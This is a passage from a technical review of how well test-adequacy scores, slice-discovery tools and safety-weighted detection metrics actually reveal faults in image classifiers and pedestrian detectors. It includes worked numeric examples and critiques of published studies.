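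For mutants made from a trained network, the mutation score depends heavily on the formula used. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network reads correctly. One mutant misreads the first two images, and another misreads all four. The standard score is the share of mutants that misread at least one image, which is 100% here. *DeepMutation* counts the digits that each mutant misreads and divides the total by the number of mutants times the ten possible digits, which gives (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 25%. A third formula finds the share of mutants that misread each image and averages those shares, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 75%.

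Test images generated to kill some mutants seem to help kill others. Riccio and colleagues generated new images to kill mutants that the original test set had missed, holding one mutant back each time. The enlarged test sets killed the held-back mutant 82% of the time on average. The networks were a digit classifier and a model that estimates where an eye is looking. The result shows that a test set can generalise from one planted fault to another, but it does not show whether it also generalises to real faults.

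### From no correlation to 0.99

Neuron coverage dates from 2017, and several groups had tested it by about 2020. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues summarise these studies as showing no significant correlation between neuron coverage and either the number of wrong predictions or the number of faults found. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a weak correlation with robustness. Vekariya and colleagues, citing Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), say the score is uninformative because a few images can bring neuron coverage to 100%, and testers can still find more failures after that.

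Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left neuron coverage out for this reason and tested the newer scores on eight classifiers, for tasks ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They counted faults rather than wrong predictions, because one fault can cause many wrong predictions. To identify the faults, they used another network to extract the visual features of each misclassified training image, then used a clustering program to group images with similar features. Each group counts as one fault, and a test set finds the fault if it contains at least one image from the group. If a network has four faults, a test set with 50 errors from one group finds 25% of them, while a test set with three errors, each from a different group, finds 75%. Each classifier had between 191 and 3,118 faults.

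The researchers drew 300 random subsets of the training images at each of many sizes, and calculated every score and the share of faults found for each subset. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column shows the error when the researchers used the scores to predict the share of faults that subsets of the test images would find.

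| Score | Correlation with share of faults found | Average prediction error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score by category | 0.98 to 1.00 | 9 |
| Standard mutation score | 0.45 to 0.92 | – |
| Mutation score averaged over images | below 0.1 | – |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.99 to 1.00 | 17 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.99 to 1.00 | – |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.99 to 1.00 | 18 |

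Even with correlations this high, no single threshold works for every network. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to finding 80% of the faults in one classifier and 20% in another. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore use each network's training images to fit a separate curve, which predicts the share of faults a test set finds. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did not predict this share accurately. For two of the classifiers, the true share rose about eight times as steeply as the predicted share.

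The count of faults also has limits. The researchers inspected the groups with heat maps of the features, which can confirm that the images in a group are similar in the features used for clustering, but similar images may still fail for different reasons. A more serious limit for safety is that the groups come from errors on images already collected, and the final comparison counted only faults that the available test images could expose. If no image shows a person with an umbrella, a failure to detect people with umbrellas is not counted, and a test set can find 100% of the counted faults without revealing it.

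### Larger test sets find more of everything

The correlations of 0.99 pool subsets of all sizes, and size alone could produce them. Imagine a useless score that assigns each image to one of 1,000 buckets by lottery and reports the share of buckets filled. Suppose also that the network has 300 faults and that one image in 2,000 exposes any given fault. On average, the result is:

| Images in the test set | Buckets filled by lottery | Faults found |
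|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

Across these sizes, the lottery score ranks the test sets almost perfectly by faults found, but among test sets of 1,000 images each, its correlation with faults found is zero. A developer can only tell whether the score adds information beyond the number of images by comparing test sets of the same size.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage score should never fall when a tester adds images. The number of faults found never falls either, so the two tend to rise together as a test set grows.

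Kim and colleagues criticize Neural Coverage, a 2023 score that can fall when images are added to the test set. For a single unit, the score is the variance of the unit's outputs. Two images with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two images with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests at least as much. Its developers proposed ignoring images that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. Kim and colleagues found that a different order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. They also object that the developers validated it by assuming that a more diverse test set should score higher, a check that a score can pass even if it has no connection to faults.

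In the results from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, the average over images had a correlation below 0.1. It is the only formula that does not grow with the test set, so its low correlation fits the suspicion that size drives the other correlations. This doesn't show that the average is worthless, because a score that ignores size cannot correlate strongly with an outcome that depends mainly on size.

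The mutation score predicted the faults found on new images about twice as accurately as the other two scores in the comparison. Networks make more errors on test images than on training images, so a set of test images should expose more faults than an equally large set of training images. Input distribution coverage is computed without the network, so it cannot reflect this difference, and its predictions were too low for all eight classifiers. The mutation score's predictions were closer, perhaps because mutants fail on images that are nearly too hard for the original network.

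Test-set size may also explain part of the disagreement with the older studies. Neuron coverage reaches its maximum after a few images, so it can't rise further as larger test sets find more faults. Surprise coverage with 1,000 buckets can keep rising for thousands of images. It would therefore correlate better with the number of faults found, even if neither score were higher for good test sets than for bad ones of the same size.

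Calculating the correlation separately for each subset size would settle much of this, and 300 subsets per size are enough. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses the appropriate design for a related question. Each selection method must choose the same number of test images, and the paper compares the methods by how many wrong predictions they find and how many groups those predictions form.

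### A cheaper substitute for mutants

Vekariya and colleagues propose Latent Space Class Dispersion, a score that does not depend on the number of images. It uses the outputs of the network's last layer before the final probabilities. For each category, the program averages these outputs over the training images to find a centre, then calculates the mean distance of the category's test images from that centre. If three test images of one category lie 1, 1 and 4 units from their centre, the value for that category is 2. The score is the average of these values over all categories. A higher score is supposed to mean that the test set reaches regions where the network has had little training.

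On 129 mutants of three small classifiers (for digits, house numbers and German traffic signs), the new score's correlation with the mutation score averaged 0.87, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. The new score was also about 36 times as fast to calculate. But plain accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at −0.95.

The reason is that the study defines its mutation score as the share of images on which a mutant and the original network disagree. If the original reads 98.6% of the digits correctly and a mutant reads 60%, the two must disagree on between 38.6% and 41.4% of the images, so the mutant's accuracy almost completely determines its score. The study also calculated its values separately for each mutant. Its correlation therefore describes which mutants are more badly damaged and gives a developer little basis for choosing among test sets.

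Calculating dispersion requires the true category of every image. Once annotators have supplied those categories, a developer can also count the network's errors without further annotation.

Vekariya and colleagues also compared the ordinary test sets with sets of "corner cases", which they made by adding effects such as fog or blur to images and keeping those that the network then got wrong. Dispersion rose sharply in all three cases, for example from 25 to about 57 for the digits. That is unsurprising, because an image the network gets wrong will usually lie far from the centre of its true category. Surprise coverage behaved less consistently:

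| Images | Size of test set | Size of corner-case sets | Surprise coverage, test set | Surprise coverage, corner cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 12,868 to 14,129 | 0.43 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| House numbers | 26,032 | 14,216 to 14,390 | 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 12,631 | 13,327 to 14,476 | 0.58 | 0.77 to 0.80 |

Surprise coverage fell for the house numbers, although the network got more than 90% of the corner cases wrong. Vekariya and colleagues suspect that outliers in the training data caused the drop. Set size is another possible explanation, since the score rose where the corner-case sets were larger than the test set and fell where they were smaller. But size cannot fully explain the changes, because the score rose by about a third for the traffic signs, where the corner-case sets were only 6% to 15% larger.

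### How closely mutants resemble real faults

A high mutation score is more informative if mutants fail on the same images as networks with real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, measured this overlap for 62 documented faults, each with a faulty and a corrected version of the network. They applied DeepCrime's operations to the corrected version to create mutants, and trained every network five times. For each test image, they calculated how often it exposed the real fault and how often it exposed the mutant. A mutant's realism is the sum, over all images, of the smaller of these two values, divided by the sum of the larger.

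Suppose three images expose the real fault in 80%, 20% and 0% of the trainings, and the mutant in 40%, 20% and 60%. The realism is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.375. Identical percentages for the fault and the mutant would give 1.

Median realism was only about 0.15 to 0.30 for most of DeepCrime's operations, although its developers took them from real mistakes. Some mutants scored close to 1, but no operation produced realistic mutants consistently. Realism was also largely unrelated to how hard a mutant was to kill, so keeping only the hardest mutants to kill does not select the most realistic ones. Ahmed and colleagues kept the settings that often scored well on both realism and difficulty, which reduced the mutants for 24 further faults from 4,939 to 2,194 without much change in typical quality.

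The mutants' low realism weakens the case for the mutation score but does not refute it. Even if a mutant and a model with a real fault fail on different images, a varied test set could still be better than a narrow one at exposing both. Ahmed and colleagues measured the mutants themselves and did not compare test sets' mutation scores with the real faults those sets find.

### Object detectors

There is very little evidence on detectors. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, adapted the mutation score to them and tried it on seven networks and eight test sets from three industrial robot projects. They make a mutant by switching off units at random, singly or in contiguous blocks, while the detector runs, and then compare the mutant's boxes with the original detector's. Two boxes match if they have the same category and an IoU above 0.5. An original box without a match is a "miss",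 and a mutant's box without a match is a "ghost".

If the original reports 80 people and the mutant reports 60 of them plus 10 new boxes, the miss score is 20 / 80 = 25% and the ghost score is 10 / (20 + 60 + 10) = 11%. Lu and colleagues report that their new scores distinguish between test sets better than the traditional count of killed mutants. A single image can kill a mutant, so both good and mediocre test sets can score high on the traditional count.

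A score can distinguish between test sets without ranking them correctly. This one uses the original detector's output as the reference, so if the original detector already misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the mutant has no box to lose and that pedestrian cannot raise the miss score. The score therefore reflects how well a test set exposes added disturbance rather than the detector's existing weaknesses.

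The classifier results do not carry over easily to object detectors either. Distance-based surprise coverage needs one predicted category per image, but a street scene may contain several pedestrians, some of whom the detector misses. The mutation score that did best for Abbasishahkoo and colleagues counts the categories in which each mutant fails. If a detector's only category is "pedestrian", each mutant can fail in at most one category, so the formula becomes the standard score, whose correlations were as low as 0.45.

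Using the umbrella detectors from the last section, a team could assemble test sets of 1,000 images each, vary the share of people under umbrellas from none to 5%, and check whether the adequacy score rises with that share. There is little reason to expect neuron coverage to rise, since people without umbrellas may already activate all the same units. No one seems to have published such a test for any adequacy score on a pedestrian detector.

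## Do tools that look for hidden weaknesses find the ones that are there?

A test set may contain 200 people under umbrellas, and the detector may miss most of them, yet nobody will notice if they are labelled only "pedestrian". An adequacy score does not help, because the images that reveal the weakness are already in the set. Slice discovery tools are meant for this situation. They search a labelled test set and a model's answers for slices, which are subsets of the data, on which the model performs poorly.

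Nearly all tests of these tools use image classifiers. To apply such a tool to a pedestrian detector, the developer crops each labelled person from the street scene and records whether the detector found that person.

### From a heap of errors to a described group

Domino, a tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, works in three steps that most similar tools share in some form. It first turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the image shows. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. Two photos of a person under an umbrella should therefore have similar embeddings, even if the streets in the background look different.

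The second step sorts the images into groups. For each image and each group, the program multiplies four quantities:

(size of the group) × (closeness of the image to the group's centre) × (frequency of the image's true class in the group)^γ × (frequency of the model's answer in the group)^γ.

It adds up the products for each image and adjusts the groups until the images as a whole are as probable as possible. If γ is 0, it groups images by appearance alone. If γ is very large, it puts all the missed pedestrians in one group, whatever they look like, so the developer has to choose a value in between.

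In the third step, the program describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the whole class, since otherwise the description might just be "pedestrian". It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding fits best.

### Domino's planted slices

Natural weak slices come without a complete list, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted theirs. They built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, using the rare, correlated and mislabelled subgroups described earlier. They scored each tool by precision-at-10:

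precision-at-10 = the highest value, over all reported slices, of (top ten images that belong to the planted slice) / 10.

If a tool reports three slices, and 2, 7 and 0 of their respective top ten examples show people under umbrellas, its precision-at-10 for the umbrella slice is 0.7, because the best-matching slice sets the score.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, and the earlier tools at most 23%. Domino's true rate may be a little higher, because later checks showed some planted slices were not weak. Even so, a tool that misses more than half of the failures it was built to find gives little reassurance. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that Domino could give developers a false sense of security.

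With trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than those from another large pretrained image network, but both beat the classifier's own internal values by nearly 15 points. That gap was much smaller for correlated slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue also has to represent it.

On those correlated slices, a baseline that sorted images only by true class and the model's answer beat Domino's grouping method. If a bird classifier has learned to rely on the sky, most of its false positives will be images of sky without birds, so sorting by type of error is enough to group them.

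Precision-at-10 has two weaknesses. It takes the best match among all reported slices, so a tool that reports many slices can score well by luck. For example, if 20% of all missed pedestrians have umbrellas and a tool returns 20 random groups of ten missed pedestrians, there is a 49% chance that at least one group includes five or more pedestrians with umbrellas. The score also ignores every image in a slice after the first ten.

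### SpotCheck, where every blind spot is known

When a tool tests a classifier trained on real photographs, a reported slice that matches no planted one may be a false alarm or a real weakness that nobody planted. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) removed this doubt by using generated pictures of simple shapes. Its benchmark, SpotCheck, trains networks to tell whether a picture contains a square. Six to eight features, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of a rectangle, vary from picture to picture.

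The team planted each blind spot by choosing a combination of features and mislabeling every training picture that had it. They made 100 networks with one to three blind spots each. The networks were right about 99% of the time outside the blind spots and almost never inside them, so any unplanned weakness could affect only a small share of pictures.

A reported slice matches a blind spot if at least 80% of the slice's images belong to the blind spot. A tool counts as having found the blind spot if its matching slices together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. Suppose a blind spot consists of 100 images of people under umbrellas. The tool reports one slice of 50 images, including 45 from the blind spot, and another of 40 images, including 36 others from the blind spot. Both slices match, since 90% of the images in each belong to the blind spot, and together they contain 81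 of its 100 images, so the tool has found it.

The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported slices that belong to no blind spot. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public collection, planting blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals. They lowered both 80% limits to 50% because this task is harder.

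| Tool | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own tool, reduces the network's internal values to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence and looks for clusters. It came first in both tests but found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs, even with the more lenient limits. Spotlight and Domino swapped places between the two tests, so a developer cannot rely on a ranking from generated shapes to choose a tool for street scenes.

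The trends varied less between the two tests than the rates did. In both tests, the tools found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them, often because they merged several into one slice. They also tended to do worse on narrowly defined blind spots. With the generated shapes, all four tools did worse when the blind spot depended on the square's position in the image. This is worrying for road vehicles, where a pedestrian's position in the image matters a lot.

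Plumb and colleagues tuned the tools on 20 separate networks with known blind spots. A developer with a new detector has no such set of known blind spots to tune them on. Two settings that performed almost equally on average also differed considerably in how well they found blind spots of different breadth.

The low false discovery rates cover only the top-ranked slices from networks in which the tool found at least one blind spot. Each of the 100 networks had a blind spot, so the trial couldn't measure how often a tool would present a convincing slice from a network without one. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reuses a version of SpotCheck with four varying features to compare a newer tool with PlaneSpot.

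### CB-SLICE and the tools of 2025 and 2026

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher recovery rates with concept bottleneck models. These networks first estimate a list of named concepts, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then use only those estimates to produce an answer. The developer can overwrite one concept and see how the answer changes.

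CB-SLICE uses this to find the concepts that most influence the answers for misclassified images. It groups those images by their estimates for these concepts, then labels each group with the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

The team used four data sets with known weak slices. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds, so the weak slices are the birds whose backgrounds don't match. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red so that the network would rely on the colour, and made pairs of twos rare.

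The table shows results for jointly trained concept bottleneck models. The first figure is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known slice.

| Data set | Domino | HiBug2 (2025) | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% / 24% | 25% / 25% | 0% / 4% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64% / 53% | 40% / 39% | 10% / 9% | 84% / 66% |
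| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% / 40% | 50% / 44% | 13% / 11% | 91% / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | 41% / 2% | 50% / 56% | 5% / 1% | 100% / 95% |

In Domino's second set of figures, nearly nine of the top ten images on MetaShift were correct, but only 40% of the whole slice was. An engineer who looked only at the first ten images, as precision-at-10 does, would greatly overestimate the slice's accuracy.

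CB-SLICE's lead probably has several causes. Konforti and colleagues think much of it comes from grouping only the misclassified images. If most errors come from two known slices, even a crude grouping of the errors would do fairly well. The simple clustering method in their comparison did not take errors into account, so the comparison cannot show how much the concepts contribute.

More importantly, the concept lists for all four data sets included the attributes that define the weak slices. The team added the background to the list for Waterbirds and "red" to the one for MNIST-Sum. The tool therefore only had to select the right concept from a list, not come up with it.

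Applying CB-SLICE to a pedestrian detector would also require building a concept bottleneck model for the task and labelling its training data with concepts. The developer might then be studying the weaknesses of that model, which may differ from those of the detector in the car.

### Searching a list of attributes

A safety engineer usually already has a list of the people and conditions that the detector must handle, because the ODD names them. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from that list. Their systematic weakness detector uses CLIP to label each cut-out person as male or female, adult or young, in dark or bright clothes, and so on. This produces a table with one row per person, one column per attribute and a final column for the tested detector's errors.

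A program called SliceLine then goes through every single attribute value and every pair, and ranks them by

score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (number of people outside the slice) / (number inside).

The second term heavily penalises small slices. In the earlier umbrella example, people under umbrellas made up 2% of pedestrians, and the detector missed 65% of them against 21% overall. The score is 0.95 × 2.1 − 0.05 × 49 = −0.45. The whole data set scores 0, so this slice would rank below it despite the large gap in miss rates. A slice with 1% of the people needs more than six times the average error rate to score above zero.

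CLIP also gets many labels wrong, which makes the measured difference in miss rates between groups smaller. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 people "umbrella", and 600 of them have one. It labels another 2,000 "no umbrella", and 1,600 of them don't have one. The detector misses 50% of the people with umbrellas and 10% of the others. Among those labelled "umbrella", it misses 300 + 40 = 340, or 34%. Among those labelled "no umbrella", it misses 200 + 160 = 360, or 18%, so the measured gap is 16 points instead of 40.

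If the engineer knows how often each label is right, she can undo the dilution:

corrected error = (a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

where a and b are the observed error rates for people with and without the label, p is the share of "umbrella" labels that are right, and q is the share of "no umbrella" labels that are right. Here that gives (0.34 × 0.8 − 0.18 × 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.5, the true rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate p and q from 60 samples per attribute value. If p + q is close to 1, the label says almost nothing about the person, and the tool discards the slice as invalid.

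The formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's. Among people who really have umbrellas, the detector must miss those CLIP labelled correctly at the same rate as those CLIP mislabelled. But a dark or blurred image is hard for both networks.

Suppose the detector misses 30% of the 600 people whose umbrellas CLIP recognised and 80% of the 400 whose umbrellas it overlooked. The true miss rate is still 50%. The observed miss rates are now 22% for "umbrella" and 24% for "no umbrella", so the umbrella group looks slightly better. The corrected rate is 20%.

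Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms that would fix this, and report that the assumption does not always hold in their experiments. They leave the terms out of the tool because estimating them would take too much human labour. The final version of the tool merges the slices it finds with and without the correction.

### A planted test without images

The planted test used the earlier synthetic table of 200,000 rows. Its nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single values and 144 pairs, or 162 candidate slices, of which about 30 were weak. To stand in for CLIP's labels, the team gave each attribute a second, partly wrong column. They ran the test 100 times at each of three levels of label quality: more than 80%, 40 to 70%, and 10 to 40% of labels correct.

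With good labels, the tool found almost the same slices as a search on the true attributes, with or without the correction. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few slices with very strong signals. The merged version still found most of the weak slices, but it also produced more false reports.

This is good evidence that the search and the arithmetic work, but the test used no images, no CLIP and no detector. The team also generated the table "without the influence of correlations", so label errors were unrelated to detector errors. This guaranteed that the independence assumption, which the correction depends on most, would hold in the test.

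### Faces with true labels

CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with existing attribute labels, provides a harder test. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked whether a widely used image classifier recognised the main subject as a person, which it did for 94.4% of the photographs. The failures were natural, and the team could use the true attribute labels to find the weak slices independently.

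The tool's top seven slices included the six worst true ones. All seven involved hats, which seem to lead the classifier to output "artifact" instead of "person". The test therefore shows that the tool can find several variants of one strong weakness, but not that it can find six separate ones.

| Slice | Error with true labels | Error with CLIP's labels | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 69% | 38% | 61% |
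| Hat, no beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Hat, not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |

CLIP's labels understated all of these error rates. The correction overestimated the rate for six of the top seven slices, by up to 18 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer an overestimate to an underestimate because it is safer. The correction also removed a mistake from the uncorrected search, which had ranked people with hats and pale skin first although CLIP is bad at recognising pale skin.

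The team then compared the top slice from each of three rival tools with the five worst true slices. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of images in both slices divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.13 to 0.24 for Domino, about 0.32 for Spotlight and 0.11 to 0.16 for SVM FD. Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's errors. Its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person", while SVM FD's description mentioned the hat.

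These values are low partly because of how the tools were compared. Rivals that look for errors tend to leave out the images that the classifier got right, while a true slice includes them. A tool that returned exactly the misclassified people with hats and no beards would have found the weakness, but its Jaccard index would be only 0.51, because the classifier was right about 49% of that slice. The rivals may also have found real weaknesses outside the nine attributes. But it is fair to criticize them for not giving engineers a usable description in most cases.

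### Weak slices in pedestrian models

Gannamaneni and colleagues finally ran the tool on three existing models, one that draws boxes around pedestrians and two that mark their pixels. They left out people who appeared very small. The averages in the table are calculated from the differences they report.

| Model and images | Worst slice reported | People in slice | Corrected error | Average error |
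|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k road scenes | Not blurry, partly hidden | 319 | 22% | 6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes road scenes | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 rail scenes | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% | 64% |

These data sets lack true labels for most of the attributes, so nobody can calculate how many of the slices are real. Some are plausible, since partly hidden people are harder to detect, and the rail model's trouble with young people fits the finding in *Bias Behind the Wheel* that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults.

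Other results look doubtful. The five worst slices for Faster R-CNN all include "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on sharp images of people than on blurred ones. On these images, CLIP's label "not blurry" was right in 48% of the sampled cases and "blurry" in 71%. The divisor in the correction is therefore only 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the observed rates about fivefold. With 60 samples per label, the divisor has a standard error of almost 0.09.

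The 100% error rate for the rail model is even odder. Gannamaneni and colleagues list that slice as 46 points worse than the average of 64%, but the difference is only 36 points. Their formula seems to have produced an error rate of 110%, which was then capped at 100%. A rate above 100% would mean that the estimates of label quality were off or that the independence assumption failed. Only 42% of the sampled "young" labels and 56% of the "dark skin" labels on the rail images were correct.

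A developer should treat such slices as suspected weaknesses. The next step is to label a few hundred pedestrians by hand and measure the error rate again.

### What people conclude from a slice

When a tool has no attribute list, a person has to say what the images in a slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get this right. They trained a network to recognise everyday objects in COCO photographs and did not plant any weaknesses, so all the weaknesses it had were natural. For each of five objects, including trains, skis and broccoli, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors.

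Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing where the sets came from. For each set, they looked at 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about which kind of image the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that matched the description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network recognised the object at least 20 percentage points less often in these photographs than in typical ones.

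| Source of the 20 images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the student's description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People shown random errors formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, so part of Domino's 73% reflects what people can work out from any set of errors. The percentages cover only 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers could not find 15 matching photographs for each of the other 44. Those 44 probably include the rarest groups, which matter most for safety.

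The study measures how often a reported weakness is real. It can't measure sensitivity, since nobody knows how many weaknesses the network had.

The number of images in a slice that fitted its description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools.

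These tools can report a weakness that isn't there because they select for errors. Suppose a detector finds 160 of 200 people under umbrellas, the same 80% as for everyone else. A tool can still group the 40 it missed into a slice. Every image in the slice shows an umbrella and a missed person, so the slice is coherent and its description is accurate, but the detector has no particular weakness with umbrellas. The developer has to measure recall on all 200 people to find that out.

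People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice from the two tools. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. For example, if the missed pedestrians all carry umbrellas in the rain at dusk, one engineer may blame the umbrellas and another the dim light, and they will collect different training images.

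Even a slice with a real weakness can lead to the wrong remedy. The CelebA classifier did fail on people with hats, but in its training data a picture of a person could be labeled as an object it contained, so clearer labels might help more than additional photographs of hats. In CB-SLICE's tests on Waterbirds, the network correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water. One group of errors arose when it also misjudged the bird's size, so "water background" would be an incomplete explanation.

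### Confirming a suspected cue and finding an unsuspected one

Another way to look for hidden weaknesses is to use explanation methods, which show what influenced a model's answer, for example by highlighting pixels. A person must then notice anything wrong, and Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time and is prone to confirmation bias.

The experiments with planted cues described earlier support the second point. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the tools helped only participants who knew to look for false cues, and only if the cue was visible. In Denain and Steinhardt's experiments, where a program compared the pictures, the methods were least reliable at detecting narrow failures, which average accuracy also hides.

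A developer who already suspects a cue hardly needs an explanation method. If she thinks the detector relies on zebra crossings, she can add or remove the stripes under pedestrians and count how often the result changes, much as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their planted cues. Planted triggers are similarly suited to automatic searches, because a program can try patches until one flips the answer. A detector with a gap in its training, such as one trained without images of umbrellas, may have no such patch to find.

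A tool can find an unsuspected cue only if it can express that cue. Domino chose from thousands of phrases and ranked the planted slice's name first in 35% of settings with rare subgroups, 41% with correlated ones and 39% with mislabelled ones. The name was in the top ten in roughly half of the settings. The systematic weakness detector can report only the attributes on its list. If the ODD doesn't mention umbrellas, the detector can't find the umbrella gap, however well it does on a synthetic table.

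CB-SLICE has the same limitation, and Konforti and colleagues expect it to do worse when the concept list is incomplete. To measure how much worse, they could remove "red" from the list for MNIST-Sum, retrain the network and check whether CB-SLICE still separates the uncoloured pairs of ones from the other errors.

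## Do safety-weighted detection scores react to dangerous errors?

A slice search might show that a detector misses people under umbrellas three times as often as other people, without showing whether any of the missed people were in the car's way. Safety-weighted scores are meant to take that into account. A valid score should get clearly worse when the detector misses someone the car is about to hit, and hardly change when it misses someone on a distant side street.

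### Why average precision treats near and far alike

Developers usually rank detectors by average precision (AP). A program sorts all the boxes by confidence, goes down the list and recalculates precision and recall after each box. The score is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision after the nth box. Suppose a detector finds nine of ten pedestrians and reports no false boxes. Precision stays at 100% while recall climbs to 90%, so AP is 0.9. It makes no difference whether the tenth pedestrian was 5 metres from the car or 80, because the formula contains no distance. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, make the same point with two cars, one heading straight for the vehicle and one driving away from it at a higher speed. AP counts both as one object.

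### The object criticality model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's alternative, the object criticality model (OCM), gives each object a weight κ based on three quantities. These are its present distance d, the distance r at which it would pass the car if both kept their current velocity, and the time t until that moment. The developer sets a limit for each:

κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D_max)²), κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r / R_max)²), κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t / T_max)²)

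κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second, and the limits are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. One pedestrian is 5 metres away, 4 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. All three of his values exceed 0.97, and his weight is almost 1. Another pedestrian is 80 metres away, 64 metres ahead and 48 metres to the side. She is outside both distance limits, but the car will draw level with her in 6.4 seconds, so κ_t = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and her weight is also 0.36.

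The model then replaces the counts in recall and precision with sums of weights:

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ (found) / [Σ κ (found) + Σ κ (missed)]

reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ (found) / [Σ κ′ (found) + Σ κ′ (false boxes)]

κ uses the object's true position and velocity, κ′ uses the detector's estimates, and both are capped at 1. If the detector's estimates are exact and it misses only the near pedestrian, safety-weighted recall is 0.36 / 1.36 = 26%. If it misses only the distant one, safety-weighted recall is 74%. Ordinary recall is 50% in both cases.

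An object exactly in the car's path has r = 0, which gives a value of 1, and a single value of 1 makes the whole weight 1. A pedestrian standing in the lane therefore gets full weight at 80 metres as well as at 5, and even at the 500 metres in Willers and colleagues' example, unless the tester excludes distant objects beforehand. Safety-weighted recall can also stay high despite a miss if the detector overestimates another object's weight. If two cars each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one and gives the other a weight of 0.9, recall is 0.9 / 1.0 = 90%.

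Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a box had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true centre to count as a hit, 567 combinations produced a different ranking from AP. With a looser cut-off of 4 metres, 1,425 did. The choice of score therefore affects which detector a developer would pick, but these results don't show whether the new rankings are better than AP's.

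### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler took another approach in 2020 with planning KL-divergence (PKL). They run a path planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far its plan shifts. The planner outputs probabilities for where the car will be at several future moments, and PKL compares the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) × ln(pₜ(x) / qₜ(x)),

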